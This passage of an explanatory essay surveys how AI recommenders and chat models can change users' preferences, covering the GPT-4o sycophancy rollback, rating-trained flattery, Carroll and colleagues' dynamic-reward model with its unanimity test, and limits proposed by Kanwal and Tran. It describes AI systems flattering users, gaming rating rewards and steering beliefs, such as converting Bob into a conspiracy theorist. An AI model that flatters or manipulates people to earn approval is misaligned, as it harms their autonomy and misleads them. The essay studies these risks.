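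OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the model try to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal's influence. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says that OpenAI went ahead because of good results in tests with users.

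In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people later see through, just as a longer horizon discourages clickbait. But training the model to plan for long-term satisfaction could also reward it for changing what satisfies people, as in Bob's case.

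*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, reaches a similar view of user ratings. The developers built separate models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed closely with their ordinary preference model but were unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common, so a model trained on the ratings would learn to flatter. Users also often left a useful clarifying question unrated and approved only the final answer. The developers now use the predictions only as extra scores for ranking sample responses. This puts less pressure on the chat model to exploit flaws in the predictions, but it still favours responses that users are likely to approve of.

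The broadest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and it sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

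So both the users' ratings and the preference model could reward a system for this kind of influence. The study doesn't show that training on them caused the risky conversations, and it mostly measured the potential for harm. Users may also simply like to defer to an assistant, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. But they found that some people sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A rating given during the conversation can't reflect regret that comes later.

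## Asking what a person's different possible selves would accept

People who say "it wasn't me" about a message they sent are judging their behaviour against the sort of person they want to be. Designers could ask people for such judgements in advance instead of waiting for them to feel regret. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or how they should change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a recommender has to learn its users' meta-preferences to respect their autonomy.

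They direct the argument at counterfactual reward functions, path-specific objectives and penalties for departing from natural preference shifts, which all rely on the preferences people would have had without the system. But some users welcome the change. Suppose two other readers, Ana and Tom, had the same tastes as Mira in January and June, and would also have had the same tastes as her with the chronological list. Ana installed the app because she hoped to become someone who follows national politics. Tom had sworn off political arguments and dreaded being drawn back in. The distance between actual and counterfactual tastes is 3.6 a day for both of them, so even with a perfect causal model, the company would not know that only Ana wanted the change.

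### What the company could ask

Meta-preferences come in several kinds. Tom might enjoy the commentary but wish he didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. Other meta-preferences concern the future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them. A recommender that protected this dislike would keep its user stuck with a preference they want to change.

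People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Ana may be happy to change her mind because of good arguments, but not because of headlines written to make her angry. Franklin and colleagues cite the view that hidden techniques are wrong because they leave people unable to understand why they want what they want.

The company can ask about all of this in January, because these attitudes exist in the actual world. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content beforehand.

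A news app changes people too gradually for the company to ask about each story, so it would have to ask about the whole six months. To ask honestly, it would have to tell users what difference the feed makes, and the randomised experiment provides enough information for that. The company could tell new users that 60% of people with this feed come to prefer politics, compared with 50% of people with the list, much as a leaflet reports a drug's side effects. Ana and Tom could each respond to those averages even if nobody knew their individual counterfactual preferences.

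The company could also show users what it has inferred about them. If the system concludes from someone's clicks that they love 1970s musicals, and they say they don't, it can treat the clicks as an anomaly instead of evidence of a new taste.

The answers still need to be weighed, and Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Tom loves the commentary and only faintly wishes he didn't, hiding it from him would do him little good.

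### When the system changes meta-preferences too

A recommender could get around the consent requirement by first changing what users approve of. Ashton and Franklin concede this and leave open how easy it would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both.

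The economist George made the related argument in 2001 that most changes affect only people's ordinary, first-order preferences. On this view, which Carroll and colleagues summarise in their 2024 paper on changing preferences, we can still judge whether someone is better off as long as their second-order preferences don't change along with the first-order ones.

That condition may fail for the most worrying systems. If six months of commentary lead Tom to enjoy political argument and also to despise people who avoid it, he will approve of his new tastes in June. The company would then have to decide whether to use his January meta-preferences, his June ones, or those he would have had with the list. It faced the same options for his tastes, and the last is again unobserved.

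Measuring how people feel about their preferences has some benefit, since January's answers will probably stay accurate for longer if those attitudes are more stable. But the attitudes are also harder to track, because someone who reads commentary with pleasure and someone who reads it with guilt may click on the same stories. The company therefore has to ask people how they feel.

### A model in which the reward function changes

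Carroll and colleagues set meta-preferences aside and ask how far one can get with ordinary preferences alone, even if everything about them is known. They use a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. This is a standard model of step-by-step decisions, except that the person's reward function can change. Each possible state of mind θ, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, has its own reward function. The system's action $a_t$ affects both the state of the world *s* and the state of mind:

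$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$

The function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ scores an event by the standards of the state of mind θ, even if the person is in a different one when the event happens. Carroll and colleagues loosely call the different θ's a person's "selves".

A system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so he has two possible selves. If the system shows him conspiracy theories, he believes them, and if it stops, he returns to his original state of mind.

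| Score for each step | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before he believes | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

If the company follows the first row of the table, the system should never show Bob conspiracy theories, even if he has already come to believe them. If it follows the second row, the system should always show them, even if he has stopped believing them. No policy is best for both selves, which makes the case "normatively ambiguous". In the model, the table contains everything there is to know about Bob's preferences, so the company cannot resolve the ambiguity by collecting more data.

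Adding up how satisfied Bob is at each moment would not reliably resolve his case, because this method can favour a policy that both of a person's possible selves reject. In a second example, a person starts with a self that gives 5 points to each step of inaction and 0 to each step of influence. Influence produces a new self that gives 25 points to inaction and 20 to influence. Both selves prefer inaction at every step. Over three steps, a system that does nothing scores 15. A system that influences the person twice and then stops scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the new self gives higher scores to everything.

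### Eight objectives and the preferences they require

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose scores count. The table shows what each requires from courses of events that did not happen.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Unrealised preferences required |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | None |
| Final reward | The self present at the end | None |
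| Initial reward | The self present at the start | None |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | None |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves that inaction would have produced | How likely each self was at each step under inaction |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self present at each step, if the policy leaves preferences to develop as they would have | How likely each whole history of selves was under inaction |
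| Privileged reward | One self that the designer chooses | That self's scores, even if nobody ever has them |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, separately | The scores of all of them |

"None" means that someone could score a completed history without knowing any other history. A system that plans using real-time or final reward still has to predict which self each policy would produce.

Final reward has some appeal because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But the system can choose which version of the person does the judging. Even if it acts only once, it scores 100 for converting Bob, by the believer's standards, and 10 for leaving him alone, by the original Bob's.

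The formula for natural shifts is

$\displaystyle\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Because it weights each self by its overall probability under inaction, it assumes cross-world independence, as the policy baseline for path-specific objectives does.

Constrained real-time reward does not need that assumption. The designer considers only policies that leave the probability of each possible history of people's preferences the same as under inaction, and picks the one that satisfies people most, judged at each moment by the preferences they have then. A large enough experiment could test whether a policy meets the constraint. But almost anything useful changes people a little, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constraint leaves inaction as the only acceptable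 policy.

With privileged reward, the designer picks the right self, which seems easy in Bob's case. A more ambitious version uses an ideal self, such as the one in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which appeals to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". No feed would produce this ideal Mira, so even giving Mira every possible feed would not reveal what her ideal self prefers. Franklin and colleagues add that the choice of ideal conditions is a meta-preference. Many philosophers favour calm reflection with full information, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

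### A test that every self can veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing among the selves. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every reachable self rates it at least as high as inaction:

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\displaystyle\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\displaystyle\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$

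A self is reachable if some policy could produce it. Inaction always passes, since the test compares policies with inaction and allows ties. The full objective, ParetoUD, therefore also requires Pareto efficiency, which means no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest.

In the example of Mira's feeds, inaction means showing her the chronological list. Suppose the recommender could also pick better-written stories, each worth 10% more to any reader, and that some feeds would put Mira off politics, making commentary worth nothing to her and a local report worth 0.8.

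| Feed | Tastes she has now | Tastes she would have had | Tastes if put off politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological list (3 commentary, 7 local) | 4.10 | 6.50 | 5.60 |
| Recommender (8 commentary, 2 local) | 7.60 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| Better-written (3 commentary, 7 local) | 4.51 | 7.15 | 6.16 |
| Better-written (4 commentary, 6 local) | 5.28 | 6.60 | 5.28 |

The recommender's current feed fails because two of the three selves prefer the list. The better-written feed with three pieces of commentary passes. The version with four pieces fails because the Mira who is sick of politics vetoes it, although the other two selves accept it.

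The company does not need to know which column contains the tastes Mira would really have had, because the same feeds would pass if it mixed up the column headings. It also doesn't need to compare numbers across columns. Suppose every story were worth 0.1 more to Mira in June than the company believed, an error that clicks cannot reveal. Correcting it would add about 1 to every number in a column without changing which feeds pass. A possible self also gains nothing by exaggerating its preferences, since its veto already blocks a feed outright.

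But the company then has to know how every self a person could become would judge the feed. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn this from a large and varied group of people. The company would sort people by state of mind, learn a reward function for each group, and use records of people changing over time to estimate how one state of mind leads to another. To learn what Mira would think if she became a devoted reader of commentary, it would ask people who are already devoted readers.

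This assumes that people in the same state of mind have the same reward function, however they got there, and that the company can tell which state each person is in. It also needs examples of people in every state. If a new recommender could put people in a state that nobody has been in before, there would be nobody in that state to ask. Someone worried about manipulation would most want to consult those selves.

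Adding selves can only make the test harder to pass. If some feed could make Mira distrust any story a company picked for her, the resulting self might prefer the list to every alternative, and the test would then allow nothing else. The test is therefore strictest for people who are easiest to influence. This is an advantage over an impact measure based on reachability, which gave a lower score to a recommender that could move Mira's tastes in any direction and back. But a self nobody wants to create, such as a fanatic, can also veto something that would help the actual person.

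### What the test lets through

Inaction is the only policy that passes for Bob, and the test also protects the would-be poet Derek. But it sometimes permits influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to take up either career. Both kinds of persuasion pass, because the future cook prefers cooking, the future teacher prefers teaching, and all the selves agree that staying stuck is worst.

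The test does not determine which career the system should choose, and the paper's objective breaks the tie arbitrarily. This is uncomfortable because the system would be deciding the question that Taylor found difficult. The paper suggests that future work could use rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to share the gains fairly among the selves.

An example in the paper's appendix shows a less obvious problem. A man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three units and drinks two. His original self scores this outcome 0, up from −1. His anxious new self scores it −5 because he still misses his target and now worries about it, but he would score drinking one unit even lower. Every self prefers the result to inaction,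 so the test permits a system to frighten him.

Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess. By his own standards at each point, the man started at −1 and ends at −5. Whether that is a loss depends on comparing the scores of two different selves, which the test was designed to avoid. Such comparisons let a system gain by raising a person's scores across the board, but they would also show that this man has become more miserable.

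### The same numbers in two stories

Bob's case seems to have a right answer, but Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula can find it from the structure of the model alone. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

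Diana's scores are exactly the same as Bob's, and her two selves replace each other in the same way. Yet many people who would side with the original Bob would side with the energised Diana. Suppose they are right in both cases, and that a system starts at random in one of the two situations. Any rule based only on scores and transitions must treat the two situations alike, so it can't both protect Bob from being converted and get Diana off the couch. Under the test of unambiguous desirability, the system does nothing in either situation.

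A natural objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. If designers recorded that Bob's new beliefs are false, or that Diana has often thanked her trainer afterwards, the scores would no longer match. The paper accepts this in part but questions whether designers could elicit every morally relevant fact, especially as a reward. That doubt seems right for a social media platform, which influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once. The argument shows only that scores for actions are not enough to distinguish the two cases, which might still be distinguishable in principle.

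Meta-preferences are one obvious addition. The original Bob presumably does not want to become a conspiracy theorist, while a tired Diana may well wish she felt like exercising. Carroll and colleagues agree that it may help to let reward functions directly score the change from one self to another. In their present model, people can express a view about being influenced only through their scores for actions. But Diana's score of −100 might already include everything she thinks about exercise. If so, she has considered the nudge and does not want it, and a trainer that nudged her anyway would be paternalistic.

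### Choosing on behalf of someone who will change

Philosophers discussed this problem long before recommenders existed. Derek Parfit considered whether people could judge their lives as a whole, without favouring any particular time. He concluded that they could not do so in practice, because they make every judgement at some point in their lives. He also discussed the present-aim theory, under which people should act on the aims they have now and give no special weight to later ones. Carroll and colleagues see this theory as close to initial reward, which risks entrenching early preferences.

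L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which change a person's values, raises a related problem for consent. Paul argues that a person has no rational basis for choosing such an experience, because it would replace the values that would guide the choice. Ana would decide by the values the feed is about to replace if asked in January, and by the values it gave her if asked in June.

Governments face the same choice when they nudge citizens, for instance by changing the default option on a form. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Bob as a believer would certainly approve. Pettigrew's stricter condition is that people must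 judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues say their own test generalises this condition to long series of actions.

However, Pettigrew's version leaves more room for influence. It uses what he calls global utilities, in which people give some weight to the values they hold at other times. On this view, a tired Diana could approve of a nudge she doesn't feel like having, because she also cares about what she will value an hour later.

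A weighted average of Mira's June tastes and her counterfactual tastes favours the recommender's present feed over the list only if the June tastes get more than about 42% of the weight. This assumes that a point means the same in both columns. If a point in the June column were worth twice as much, the threshold would fall to about 26%. A weighted average can give an answer where the veto test gives none, but it requires a comparison between selves that clicks cannot provide.

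*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) offers one economic account of where such weights might come from. In the theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight they give to the worldview they expect to have, compared with the one they have now. A very flexible Mira might choose the recommender in January while knowing what it would do to her tastes, and an inflexible one would refuse. The theory would be useful to a company asking for consent, but it describes how people choose and does not show that a flexible person's later self deserves more weight. A system could also presumably try to make people more flexible.

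*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers another response, which is to treat every apparent change in preferences as a person learning what they wanted all along. That would leave a single fixed target. This might fit Ana if she had always been interested in politics and needed the app to discover it. But it doesn't cover the harder cases, in which even a well-informed person's values change through drift, deliberate choice or transformation. For those, designers would need to say which kinds of change are legitimate.

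Recent work has mostly taken up that task instead of looking for a formula that avoids it. *Moral Change or Noise?* finds that methods that learn from people's choices are poorly suited to working out how and why those people's moral preferences changed. It also notes that a recommender that misjudges a change in someone's taste in music gives them worse entertainment, while the consequences can be much more severe when an AI system makes moral decisions.

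Kanwal and Tran expect that the test of unambiguous desirability would often recommend inaction in practice, and they regard influence on preferences as neither avoidable nor bad in itself. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits that they call meta-preferences:

- It must not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper commitments.
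- The person must not, at the end, strongly prefer that things had gone differently.
- It must not shift preferences too far or too fast.
- It must not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences.
- The less certain it is about what someone wants, the more it must keep their options open.

The limit on factual errors is the addition that helps most with the cases above. It would stop a system from converting Bob but still let it nudge Diana, and nobody would have to rank their possible selves. It might also rule out the dehydration case, if the system caused the man's anxiety by exaggerating the danger. But it doesn't cover moral disagreements, so it would not settle Mira's case if the commentary she reads is accurate. A limit based on people's judgement at the end is weaker than it looks, because Bob's conversion would easily pass it once he was a believer.

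The limit on how far preferences may shift brings back the comparison with another policy. In Kanwal and Tran's formula, the size of the shift at time *t* is

$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$

where $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy and *d* is a measure of distance. Because the formula compares averages, a randomised experiment can estimate it if the company can measure preferences, but it misses changes that cancel out.

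Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open because it depends on the setting. For a teaching system, they suggest comparing its influence with that of a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works poorly where people's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. A strict limit would then hold back a system helping someone to stop wanting a drug, because that person would have kept wanting it without the system.
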